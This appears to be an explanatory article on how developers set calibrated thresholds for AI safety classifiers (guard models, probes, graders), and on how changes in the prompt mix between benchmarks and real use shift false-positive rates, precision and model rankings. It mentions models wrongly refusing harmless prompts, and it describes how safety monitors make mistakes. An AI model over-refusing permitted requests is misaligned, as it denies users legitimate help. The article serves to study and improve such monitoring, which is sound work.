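# How differences between safety-benchmark prompts and real use affect calibrated thresholds

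## What is a calibrated threshold in AI safety?

In AI safety, a calibrated threshold is a cut-off on a risk score that a developer has chosen using example data, so that a system makes a certain kind of error at a known rate. Companies that offer language models to the public run automatic detectors alongside them. A detector gives each prompt or response a score that rises with the likelihood that the text is harmful, and the system flags, blocks or escalates anything that scores above the threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful requests but also turns away more ordinary users by mistake. Developers often choose the threshold using benchmark prompts before release, so the error rate they quote is the rate on those prompts.

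### From a score to a decision

A detector can score the user's prompt, the model's response or a whole conversation. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats classifying prompts and classifying responses as separate tasks, because a harmless prompt can get a harmful response. In one of its examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, which counts as criminal planning.

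It is often impossible to judge a response without knowing the question. "Sure, here is the recipe" may refer to soup or to a nerve agent. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) therefore describes a detector that takes the prompt as context but scores only the response, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, likewise score each response within its full conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a safeguard with a wider scope, which combines safety signals from several conversations.

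The detectors come in a few forms. A guard model, such as Llama Guard, is a separate model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the language model it monitors. Because the model already computes those activations, a probe takes very little extra computation to run (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). A model grader is a language model with written instructions for judging a text. Some graders return only a verdict without a score, so they have no threshold to set. Products combine several of these. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the model's own trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection, and OpenAI had already added probes for cyber abuse with an earlier model.

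Take a single prompt, "How can I kill a Python process?", which OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) gives as an example of a harmless question that a model might wrongly refuse. A programmer wants to stop a running program. Suppose a guard model receives this prompt and must output "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token. For each of the two words it computes a raw number, called a logit, and Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, convert the two logits into a score:

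$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

If the logit for "safe" is 1.5 and the logit for "unsafe" is 1.0 (invented values), the score is about 0.38. *Granite Guardian* (2024) uses a variant in which the model's first token is "Yes" or "No" and calculates the score by adding up the probabilities of different spellings of each word.

The system compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to block a prompt. It would answer the programmer's question at a threshold of 0.43 but block it at 0.35. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for Bangla-language prompts, uses 0.43 in its experiments and keeps 0.35 as a deployment setting for operators who want to catch more harmful prompts. Its policy also sends prompts to review when the classifier's uncertainty exceeds a separate cut-off.

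Other systems place two thresholds on the same score. Kramár and colleagues let a prompt through if the probe's score is low, flag it if the score is high, and pass anything in between to a larger language model. In the two-stage system of Cunningham and colleagues, a flag from the lightweight first detector only triggers a second check, so its threshold can tolerate many more false alarms than one that triggers a refusal. A system may also need many thresholds at once. *PGuard* (2026) has separate thresholds for queries and responses, for text and images, and for each category of harm. A detector that scores every token also needs a rule for combining the scores. *HaloGuard 2.0* notes that isolated spikes can trigger a single threshold, whereas a rule that requires a long run of high scores can never catch a very short harmful answer.

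### Error rates

Imagine 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and a detector with a fixed threshold. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that the detector flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of harmful prompts that it flags, here 90%. Prevalence is the share of all prompts that are harmful, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, here 90 of 189, or about 48%. More than half of the flags are false alarms despite the low FPR, because there are so many benign prompts that 1% of them (99) is more than the number of harmful prompts the detector catches (90).

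FPR, TPR and precision all depend on the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect ranking.

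A high AUROC does not guarantee good detection at a given threshold. Suppose that 2% of benign prompts score above every harmful prompt and the other 98% score below every harmful prompt. The AUROC is 0.98, but holding the FPR to 1% requires a threshold above all of the harmful prompts, so the detector catches none of them. For this reason, *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) recommends that evaluators report the TPR at a stated low FPR and treat AUROC as a complement. Deployed guards operate at low FPRs because blocking even a few percent of harmless requests annoys many customers.

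### Setting the threshold

The usual way to hit a target FPR needs only benign examples. The developer collects a calibration set *C* of benign prompts, runs the detector on each, sorts the scores, and places the threshold so that a fraction α of them lies above it. In the notation of Tehabsim and colleagues, simplified slightly, with *s(x)* for the score of prompt *x*:

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big)$$

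Here *Q* is the quantile, the value below which the given fraction of the scores falls. For a target of 1%, α is 0.01 and the threshold is the 0.99 quantile. With 1,000 benign prompts and no tied scores, the threshold is the 990th-lowest score, and ten prompts score above it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) sets thresholds for released prompt-injection detectors this way and then keeps them fixed.

The target α is the nominal FPR. The realized FPR is the fraction of a new set of benign prompts that the same threshold flags. Even when the new prompts come from the same source, the two rates will differ a little by chance, and by more when the calibration set is small. With 200 benign calibration prompts and a 1% target, only two scores lie above the threshold, so replacing a handful of prompts can shift it noticeably.

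Conformal prediction, a family of methods that *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) surveys, makes a small correction for the finite sample. It sets the threshold at the score with rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ among *n* calibration scores, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 prompts and α = 0.01, that is the 991st score instead of the 990th. With fewer than 99 prompts, the rank exceeds the number of scores, so no score in the set is high enough to support a 1% target. With this correction, the chance that a new benign prompt scores above the threshold is at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets. This guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration prompts and the new prompt could trade places without changing their joint distribution. There is no reason to expect that when the new prompt comes from a different source than the calibration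 set.

The rule also requires scores that are spread out. If 3% of benign prompts score exactly 1, the developer can flag all of them or none, so no threshold flags exactly 1% of benign prompts. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) raises this problem for guards that write out their reasoning before a verdict, since their scores tend to cluster at 0 and 1.

The quantile rule doesn't use harmful prompts, so it doesn't control the TPR. Some developers do use attacks to set the threshold. For the low-compute first stage of their system, Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold that flags the vast majority of attacks from internal testing. Kramár and colleagues minimized a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with most of the weight on false alarms.

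Developers can also set a threshold by its refusal rate, which is a share of all conversations, including harmful ones, rather than by its FPR, which is a share of benign ones. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of an earlier, single-stage classifier to give a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. That rate is close to the FPR only if harmful requests of the relevant kind are much rarer than flags.

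### Three uses of "calibrated"

So far "calibrated" has described a threshold that meets an error budget, such as 1% false alarms. Machine-learning papers more often apply the word to the score itself. A score is calibrated in this sense if it works as a probability: among all prompts that score about 0.8, about 80% are in fact harmful. The common measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

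$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

where *n_b* is the number of predictions in bin *b* and *N* is the total. If a guard model makes 200 predictions with about 90% confidence and 160 of them are right, that bin has a gap of 0.1. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) applies this measure to guard models on public benchmarks.

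A detector can do well in one of these senses and badly in the other. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) observes that a guard model may rank unsafe examples well around its threshold while its probabilities are poor. Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct the probabilities, divides the logits by a constant to make the guard less (or more) confident. In a safe-or-unsafe classifier, this doesn't change the order of the scores, so if the developer resets the threshold by the quantile rule, the guard flags the same prompts as before. Conversely, if 1% of the prompts in traffic are harmful, a detector that gives every prompt a score of 0.01 has perfectly calibrated probabilities but cannot distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones.

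"Threshold" can also mean a pass mark for a model's failure rate over a whole benchmark. The test usually covers only the language model that answers, with no detector around it. Evaluators send it a fixed set of prompts, use a grader model to judge each response, and compare the share of bad responses with the pass mark. In the o1 system card, the grader checks whether a response is unsafe and whether it refuses a harmless request.

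AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, works this way. Its official test of general-purpose chat models has 12,000 private prompts across twelve hazard categories, and a set of evaluator models judges the responses. The top grade, "Excellent", requires that fewer than 0.1% of responses be violations, or fewer than 12 responses at one per prompt. The lower grades are relative to a reference model, which MLCommons composes from the two best-performing open-weight systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A "Good" system produces between half and one and a half times as many violations as the reference model.

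A failure rate of this kind is an average over the prompts in the test, just as an FPR is an average over the benign prompts in a calibration set. OpenAI says the error rates in its system card for GPT-6 Astra come from deliberately difficult conversations and do not represent average production traffic.

### The prompt mix and three ways it can shift

A category is a group of prompts that share a topic, task or type of harm, such as coding questions, medical advice or requests for help with fraud. The prompt mix is the share of each category in a set of prompts or in live traffic. Of the 13,997 prompts that Inan and colleagues labeled for Llama Guard, 7,228 (52%) are safe, 3,915 (28%) fall under criminal planning, and 89 (0.6%) fall under suicide and self-harm. A different team with a different purpose would have ended up with different shares.

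In symbols, the distribution of prompts is a weighted sum over categories:

$$p(x) = \sum_c w_c\, p(x \mid c)$$

The weight *w_c* is the share of prompts in category *c*, and *p(x | c)* is the distribution of prompts within that category. Deployment traffic (the prompts a system receives in real use) can differ from the calibration set in either of these. A chatbot that helps students with homework is one example.

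**Composition shift** is a change in each category's share of traffic while the prompts within each category stay similar. In exam season, chemistry questions grow from 5% of the chatbot's traffic to 30%, but they are similar to the chemistry questions from the month before. If the detector raises false alarms more often on chemistry than on history, its overall false positive rate (FPR) rises.

**Prevalence shift**, or label shift, is a change in the share of harmful items while the makeup of the harmful and benign groups stays the same. For example, harmful requests could rise from one in a thousand to one in a hundred after a popular video encourages students to ask the chatbot for help with making fireworks at home, a request it already received occasionally.

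**Within-category shift** is a change in the prompts within a category, or in their scores. For example, chemistry might still make up 5% of traffic, but students now paste in entire worksheets instead of typing one-line questions, and the detector scores long texts differently.

Whether a change counts as composition shift or within-category shift depends on how finely the categories are divided. An analyst who splits chemistry into "short questions" and "pasted worksheets" would describe the last example as a change in shares. This matters because reweighting the calibration examples to match new shares can correct a threshold only for changes that the categories capture. If chemistry were a single category, the analyst would see its share stay at 5% and have nothing to reweight.

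## How does a change in the prompt mix alter error rates at a fixed threshold?

The false-positive rate (FPR) is an average over benign prompts, so changing the mix of those prompts changes the FPR even when the detector and its threshold stay the same. The size of the change depends on how much each category's share shifts and how much the detector's FPR differs between categories.

### The mixture formula

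Let *q_k* be category *k*'s share of benign traffic, and let FPR*_k*(τ) be the fraction of benign prompts in that category that score above the threshold τ. A randomly chosen benign prompt belongs to category *k* with probability *q_k*, and the detector then flags it with probability FPR*_k*(τ). Adding up over the categories gives the overall rate:

$$\text{FPR}(\tau) = \sum_k q_k\,\text{FPR}_k(\tau)$$

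The overall false positive rate (FPR) is the average of the category FPRs, weighted by each category's share of benign traffic, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest category FPR. Moving a fraction *d* of benign traffic from category *i* to category *j* changes the overall FPR by *d* × (FPR*_j* − FPR*_i*), so the mix has no effect if all categories have the same FPR.

This example uses three categories of prompts and invented numbers. "Borderline" prompts are harmless questions, on subjects such as security and medicine, that often resemble harmful requests.

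| Category | FPR within the category | Share in calibration set | Contribution to FPR | Share in deployment | Contribution to FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.2% | 80% | 0.160% | 50% | 0.100% |
| Coding | 0.5% | 15% | 0.075% | 30% | 0.150% |
| Borderline | 15% | 5% | 0.750% | 20% | 3.000% |
| All benign prompts | | 100% | 0.985% | 100% | 3.250% |

The developer aimed for 1% and gets 3.25%, although the rate within each category is unchanged. Almost all of the increase comes from borderline prompts. Moving 15% of traffic from general to borderline adds 2.22 percentage points, while moving another 15% from general to coding adds less than 0.05. Resetting the threshold could bring the total back to 1%, but would let more attacks through.

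The cause of the problem was already in the calibration set, where borderline prompts made up 5% of the benign prompts but produced 76% of the false alarms. A nurse or security engineer who asked a borderline question faced a 15% chance of a false alarm from the first day. A product that served only these users would have an FPR of 15%, the maximum under the formula.

Real detectors have error rates that differ by category of prompt. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) presents HERALD, a detector that follows a prompt through the layers of a language model, and reports its results on seven sets of benign prompts. Across four underlying models, HERALD flagged between 2.9% and 6.1% of the prompts from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and none of the coding prompts or grade-school mathematics problems. The paper's headline false-positive rate, below 1.5%, is an average that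 weights the seven sets equally. For the version built on Mistral-7B, that average is 1.4%. If half of the benign traffic resembled Alpaca and the other six sets shared the rest equally, this version would flag about 3.4% of benign prompts.

The true-positive rate (TPR) follows the same formula, with each category's share of harmful traffic as the weight. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector catches 95% of direct requests for harmful help and 60% of disguised ones. Its TPR is 91.5% if one harmful prompt in ten is disguised, and 77.5% if half of them are.

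Written as a difference, the formula also separates a change in the mix from a change inside the categories. With a prime for deployment:

$$\text{FPR}' - \text{FPR} = \sum_k (q'_k - q_k)\,\text{FPR}_k + \sum_k q'_k\,(\text{FPR}'_k - \text{FPR}_k)$$

The first sum is the effect of composition shift, and the second is the effect of within-category shift. Suppose the new security users also paste in long log files, which raises the borderline FPR from 15% to 20%. The overall rate is then 4.25%, with 2.265 points of the increase coming from the new shares and 1 point from the change within the borderline category. A developer who knew the new shares but had only the old prompts would predict 3.25% and could not anticipate the additional point. The two effects also compound, since the log files would have added only 0.25 points under the old mix.

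### Precision

A team that reviews flagged prompts cares mostly about precision, the share of flags that are correct. With π for prevalence, it is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Benchmarks often contain far more harmful prompts than real traffic does, so precision usually suffers twice in deployment, once from the lower prevalence and once from any rise in the FPR. Continuing the illustration with a TPR of 90% throughout:

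| Setting | Prevalence | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, old benign mix | 50% | 0.985% | 98.9% |
| Deployment, old benign mix | 0.1% | 0.985% | 8.4% |
| Deployment, new benign mix | 0.1% | 3.25% | 2.7% |

In a million prompts at 0.1% prevalence, 1,000 are harmful and the detector catches 900 of them. It also flags about 9,800 benign prompts under the old mix, or 11 for each harmful prompt it catches, and about 32,500 under the new mix, or 36 for each.

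It can help to write the same relation in odds (the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false):

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

Medical researchers call the last ratio the positive likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly a flag counts as evidence of harm. The new benign mix cuts it from 91 to 28.

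Expecting most flags to be correct because the FPR is low is the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that try to predict harmful behavior by language models, addresses this by reporting precision at a prevalence of 8%, its estimate of the share of malicious queries in real use. None of the models it tested combined good precision at that prevalence with a low rate of missed cases. The paper notes that malicious queries are only a proxy for harmful model behavior. Precision depends heavily on the assumed prevalence. At 8%, the detector in the illustration has a precision of 89% under the old benign mix and 71% under the new one, which many review teams would find tolerable.

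*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for models that take images as well as text, advises benchmark builders to evaluate at several prevalences. This advice is good but incomplete. The fall from 8.4% to 2.7% happens at a single prevalence, so an evaluator would also have to vary the mix of benign prompts.

Precision also differs between categories. If every category in the illustration has a prevalence of 0.1% and a TPR of 90%, then under either mix 31% of flags on general prompts are correct, compared with 15% on coding prompts and 0.6% on borderline prompts. A reviewer who applied the pooled 8.4% to a flagged borderline medical question would overestimate the chance of harm by a factor of 14. *The information mismatch, and how to fix it* (Weisenthal and Chowdhry, 2025) discusses this problem in medicine, where studies usually report a test's accuracy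 without adjusting for patients' characteristics, and doctors then use those figures to calculate how likely a particular patient is to have the disease.

### Probabilities that are right only on average

Some operators treat the score as a probability instead of using an error budget. For example, they block anything that is at least 70% likely to be harmful. This works only if a score of 0.7 corresponds to the same probability of harm in every category, which the usual calibration tests don't check.

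Suppose that a detector gives a score of 0.7 to some prompts about medicine and some about fraud, and that 50% of these medical prompts and 90% of these fraud prompts are harmful. If the test set contains equal numbers of each, 70% of the prompts that score 0.7 are harmful. This score therefore adds nothing to the expected calibration error, which pools all categories, but it is 20 points too high for medicine and 20 points too low for fraud.

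If the mix changes so that nine out of ten prompts scoring 0.7 are medical, the harmful share falls to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54. The operator expected 30 of every 100 blocked prompts at this score to be harmless, but 46 are. If instead nine out of ten are fraud prompts, 86% are harmful and the score is too low.

Temperature scaling cannot fix this, nor can any other correction that uses only the score, because it changes every 0.7 to the same new number, while the correct value is 0.5 for the medical prompts and 0.9 for the fraud prompts. The developer has to measure calibration separately in each category, which requires enough labeled prompts from each at every level of the score.

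Better-calibrated scores don't guarantee a stable FPR either. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% FPR on its training data and applied them to another benchmark, where the FPR was 17.4% and 19.5% for two sets of calibrated scores. Uncalibrated scores gave similar rates, from 16.2% to 17.4%. The two benchmarks may differ within categories as well as in their mix of categories, so the change in mix may not explain the whole increase.

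### Rankings that reverse

A pass mark for a language model's failure rate has the same weakness as a threshold on a detector's score, and the mix can even decide which of two models looks safer. In this illustration, the two models have different strengths:

| | Failures on ordinary prompts | Failures on difficult prompts | Average, 50/50 mix | Average, 95/5 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 20% | 10.5% | 1.95% |
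| Model B | 5% | 10% | 7.5% | 5.25% |

Model B fails less often than Model A on a benchmark with equal numbers of ordinary and difficult prompts, but more than twice as often in traffic where only 5% of prompts are difficult. The two models fail equally often when about 29% of prompts are difficult. If the maximum allowed failure rate were 8%, B would pass the benchmark and A would not.

The model that scores better on the benchmark may still be the better choice, because failures on difficult prompts may do more damage, for instance if those prompts ask about weapons and the ordinary ones invite rude jokes. At the 95/5 mix, Model B does less total harm if a failure on a difficult prompt is more than 7.6 times as bad as a failure on an ordinary one. A developer needs the traffic mix to estimate how often users will see a bad response, but may have good reason to weight the difficult prompts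 heavily when trying to limit the worst outcomes.

Researchers who compare classifiers have long faced a version of this problem. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* criticizes ranking classifiers by accuracy, because the ranking depends on how common each class is, which is often unknown or changing. If only one case in a thousand belongs to the class of interest, a classifier that never predicts that class is 99.9% accurate.

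A reversal like the one between A and B requires each model to be better in at least one category. A model that is better in every category has the lower overall failure rate under any mix, provided that both models face the same mix. Models in live products face different mixes. Suppose Model C fails on 2% of ordinary and 12% of difficult prompts, and Model D on 3% and 14%. If half of C's users' prompts are difficult but only a tenth of D's are, C has an overall failure rate of 7% and D has 4.1%, even though D is worse in both categories. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox.

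### Does prevalence itself change the FPR?

The precision calculation lowered the prevalence from 50% to 0.1% and left the TPR at 90% and the FPR at 0.985%. Textbooks support holding these two rates fixed. In medicine, the TPR is called sensitivity, and 1 minus the FPR is called specificity. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating both as "inherently stable measures of test performance", although it adds that study design and population can cause them to vary in practice. In machine learning, *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) counts it as a strength of the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve that uniformly subsampling one class does not change it.

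The word "uniformly" matters because the FPR, which is a rate among benign prompts, depends on the makeup of those prompts and not on the number of benign or harmful prompts. Deleting half of the benign prompts at random raises the prevalence but leaves the FPR unchanged, apart from chance. Deleting only the borderline ones also raises the prevalence, but in the three-category illustration it cuts the FPR from 0.985% to 0.25%.

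Medical researchers have debated this condition for decades. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out that a study can misrepresent a test's performance if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. The resulting variation in performance between settings is called the spectrum effect, or spectrum bias. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain how it arises. Many diseases lie on a continuum. A doctor diagnoses diabetes, for example, when blood glucose is above a cut-off, and every measurement contains some error. The error rarely matters for someone far from the cut-off but can easily put someone close to it on the wrong side. A test therefore makes more mistakes in a population with many people near the cut-off.

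Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations, each with the disease in 20% of people. In the first, the underlying trait followed a single bell curve, with many people close to the cut-off, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the second, most people were clearly ill or clearly healthy, and sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%.

Their hypothetical example of a family doctor shows the effect on precision. The doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection, which about 10% of his patients with respiratory symptoms have. One report compared 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from the orthopedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and a specificity of 97%. With those figures, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection. A second report tested the general population and found a sensitivity of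 72% and a specificity of 92%, which give a 50% chance. Both calculations use the correct prevalence, so if the doctor had read only the first report, adjusting for prevalence alone would still have given him the wrong answer.

A safety benchmark that pairs blatant attacks with bland everyday questions resembles the hospital study, because harmfulness also comes in degrees. A detector can separate the two extremes and still handle the cases in between poorly. If real users ask more of these intermediate questions, the FPR is likely to be higher and the TPR lower than on the benchmark.

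However, the medical results don't predict the direction of the error for every detector. When Usher-Smith and colleagues lowered the prevalence by moving the whole population away from the cut-off, sensitivity fell but specificity rose, because fewer healthy people remained near the cut-off. A detector affected in the same way would raise fewer false alarms in deployment than on the benchmark. In the three-category illustration, the FPR rises because benign traffic moves toward the borderline. A developer has to check where the benign prompts lie, because they can't tell from the prevalence alone.

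Accuracy does vary with prevalence in real data on medical tests. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a statistically significant association. Pooled across the review, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for every point that prevalence rose. The interpretation is disputed. *Why sensitivity and specificity were ‘associated with’ prevalence*, a comment on a later analysis of 6,909 diagnostic studies, objects that those studies covered different tests for different conditions, and that a test needs very high specificity to be useful where a disease is rare. Prevalence would then be associated with accuracy because doctors use different tests for rare and common conditions. The comment also distinguishes prevalence from spectrum, using the example of home pregnancy tests, whose sensitivity depends on the number of days since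 conception. Sensitivity need not change when a clinic sees more pregnant women, but it does change when a larger proportion of them are very early in pregnancy.

Webb and Ting criticized ROC analysis for failing to handle certain changes in class shares. Fawcett and Flach (2005) replied in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* that the criticism applies mainly to one of two general types of problem, and that ROC analysis should still work for real examples of the other type.

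The mixture formula is compatible with both sides, and chatbot traffic can contain both kinds of change. In the earlier example of the fireworks video, prevalence rises and the FPR doesn't change. If the company instead starts selling to security firms, harmful and borderline prompts increase together. Suppose that 1% of security and medical prompts are harmful, compared with 0.05% of all other prompts, and that security and medical prompts grow from 5% to 20% of traffic. Prevalence then rises from about 0.10% to 0.24%, and with the category rates used earlier, the FPR rises from about 1% to about 3.2%. A plot of FPR against prevalence would show a strong association, but the growth in security and medical prompts caused both to rise.

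A spectrum effect can change a detector's error rates without changing the probability that a flag is correct. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reserve the term "spectrum bias" for cases where the variation also affects the likelihood ratios, and through them the probability of disease after a test. They examined cervical smear results from 1,781 women and found that the test's accuracy varied with age, study setting and human papillomavirus test result, but not all of these factors changed the likelihood ratios. Similarly, if a new prompt mix raises a detector's TPR from 60% to 90% and its FPR from 1% to 1.5%, the ratio between them is still 60. At the same prevalence, a flag is as likely to be correct as before, but the FPR now exceeds the detector's 1% budget by half.

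## How do the prompts in safety benchmarks differ from those in real use?

Safety benchmarks consist largely of harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them, in proportions the designers choose. People mostly use chatbots for writing, advice, information and code, and the mix of these uses changes with the season and even the day of the week.

### How benchmark designers choose their prompts

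The official test set for version 1.0 of AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark described earlier, has 1,000 prompts for each of twelve hazards (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), so indiscriminate weapons count as much as defamation. Medical, legal, financial and electoral advice share a single category. Within each hazard, half of the prompts are written as if by "naive" users, who ask for the harmful thing outright, and half as if by "knowledgeable" users, who add a misleading context such as a claim to be a safety researcher.

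All of these imagined users are malicious or vulnerable. AILuminate has no sample of ordinary requests, so it cannot be used to measure a false positive rate. It also leaves out the most skilled attackers, who refine complex prompts in response to a model's answers. Fifteen volunteers checked 30 to 50 prompts each for realism, and the prompts generally passed, but checking individual prompts gives little evidence of whether the mix is realistic.

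SORRY-Bench follows the same principle but divides unsafe requests more finely, into 44 categories with ten base prompts each. HarmBench, which researchers often use to compare attacks, has 400 text items, of which 200 are plain harmful requests, 100 come with a passage of context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. A quarter of an overall score on the text items therefore depends on copyright.

Two other benchmarks focus on false alarms. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that look harmful, like the earlier question about killing a Python process, and 200 harmful counterparts. OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts of this kind, produced with language models, and a hard subset of about 1,000 that strong models often refused. The refusal rate on the hard subset will tend to overstate the rate on other borderline prompts, because its prompts were chosen based on past refusals. In the three-category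 illustration above, all the harmless prompts in both benchmarks are borderline.

WildGuardMix, a dataset for training and testing guard models, has about 92,000 examples. It deliberately includes both harmful and benign prompts, and both direct and disguised ones. Ghosh and colleagues describe it as mostly synthetic.

Researchers also pool existing datasets, and the harmful share then depends on which datasets they include and how much they take from each. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts, capping most of them at 10,000 examples. The combined dataset has 105,000 examples, 47% of them malicious. Five of the 18 datasets are entirely benign (one is a set of emails from the energy company Enron), and six are entirely malicious.

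The datasets differ in much more than topic. Fomin trained a classifier on features of a language model's activations, and it identified which dataset an example came from 96.6% of the time. A detector can therefore learn to treat anything formatted like an Enron email as harmless. When Fomin tested a probe on new examples from datasets it had trained on, its AUROC was 0.997. When he tested it on each dataset in turn, leaving that dataset out of training, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Accuracy also fell on datasets that contain both malicious and benign examples, so the datasets with only one of the two don't explain the whole drop.

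### Why designers balance categories and add hard cases

When a benchmark has equal numbers of prompts for each hazard, an evaluator can measure rare hazards as precisely as common ones. If a model fails on 1% of 1,000 prompts about a hazard, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points either way. To get the same precision from a random sample of real traffic, the evaluator would need ten million messages if one in 10,000 concerned the hazard. A sample of 12,000 would contain about one message about it.

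Hard cases also save effort. If two models handle almost every plain request correctly, more plain requests will reveal little, but a few hundred disguised ones may show a clear difference between the models. Past traffic is also a poor guide to attacks, because attackers choose their prompts. A trick that almost nobody used last month can become common once someone publishes it.

Any choice of weights also involves a judgment about importance. If an evaluator weighted hazards by their frequency, a model's failures on weapons could have almost no effect on the average. Equal weights prevent this, but they don't measure severity either. Ghosh and colleagues use OECD definitions, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm and a risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. They say they did not develop their list of hazards to assess the risk of actual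 harm.

With this design, the overall failure rate does not estimate how often users will see a failure, as OpenAI acknowledges for its GPT-6 Astra tests. AILuminate partly compensates by also giving results for each hazard, which Ghosh and colleagues justify by saying that different deployments may have different hazard profiles. A company that knew how often its own users raised each hazard could reweight those results, but it would still be assuming that its users phrase their requests roughly as the benchmark does.

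### What people use chatbots for

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort messages by topic, taking one from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Toward the end of the period, practical guidance (such as tutoring and how-to advice) made up about 29% of messages, and writing and information-seeking made up about 24% each. Over the whole period, computer programming accounted for 4.2%, relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, and games and role play 0.4%.

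In a year, the share of writing fell from 36% to 24% and that of technical help from 12% to about 5%, while information-seeking rose from 14% to 24%. If a developer had calibrated a detector on a perfectly representative sample of ChatGPT traffic in mid-2024, technical prompts would have been more than twice as common in that sample as in real traffic a year later. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the same three topics were still the largest in the summer of 2026, and that multimedia (making, analyzing or finding images and other media) had grown to 7.8% of messages.

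Chatterji and colleagues studied only part of ChatGPT's traffic. They excluded business and education accounts, logged-out users, people who gave their age as under 18, people who had opted out of sharing messages for training, deleted conversations, and banned or deactivated accounts. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of economic use, but they probably remove a disproportionate number of harmful requests, since a company may ban people for making them and users may delete conversations they want to hide.

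Users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, ask for a different mix of tasks. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai in a week of February 2026. This is more than eight times the share of programming in ChatGPT, but the comparison is rough because Anthropic's category is broader than programming, the ChatGPT figure is older, and Anthropic counts conversations while the ChatGPT study counts messages. Chatterji and colleagues noticed a similar gap in earlier data and attributed it partly to differences between the two companies' users.

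The mix of uses on Claude.ai is also changing. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter breaks and says growing sign-ups brought in more casual users.

The mix of topics in real use changes even within a week. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from about 35% of chat conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends, with more emotional support, medical questions and investment advice and less business correspondence. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. If a detector raises more false alarms on medical and emotional topics, a threshold that meets a 1% false-alarm target on weekdays could exceed it on weekends.

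### Coding and agents

Chat statistics miss a growing part of AI use, in which a model works through a long task with little human input. Anthropic's March report describes coding moving from the chat window to the programming interface (API) that developers use, much of it through the coding agent Claude Code. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks rose by 14% in API traffic and fell by 18% on Claude.ai. In a separate study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that coding agents are active in more than twice as large a proportion of GitHub projects as in late 2025. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which tracks ChatGPT use by topic, excludes enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that the data therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use.

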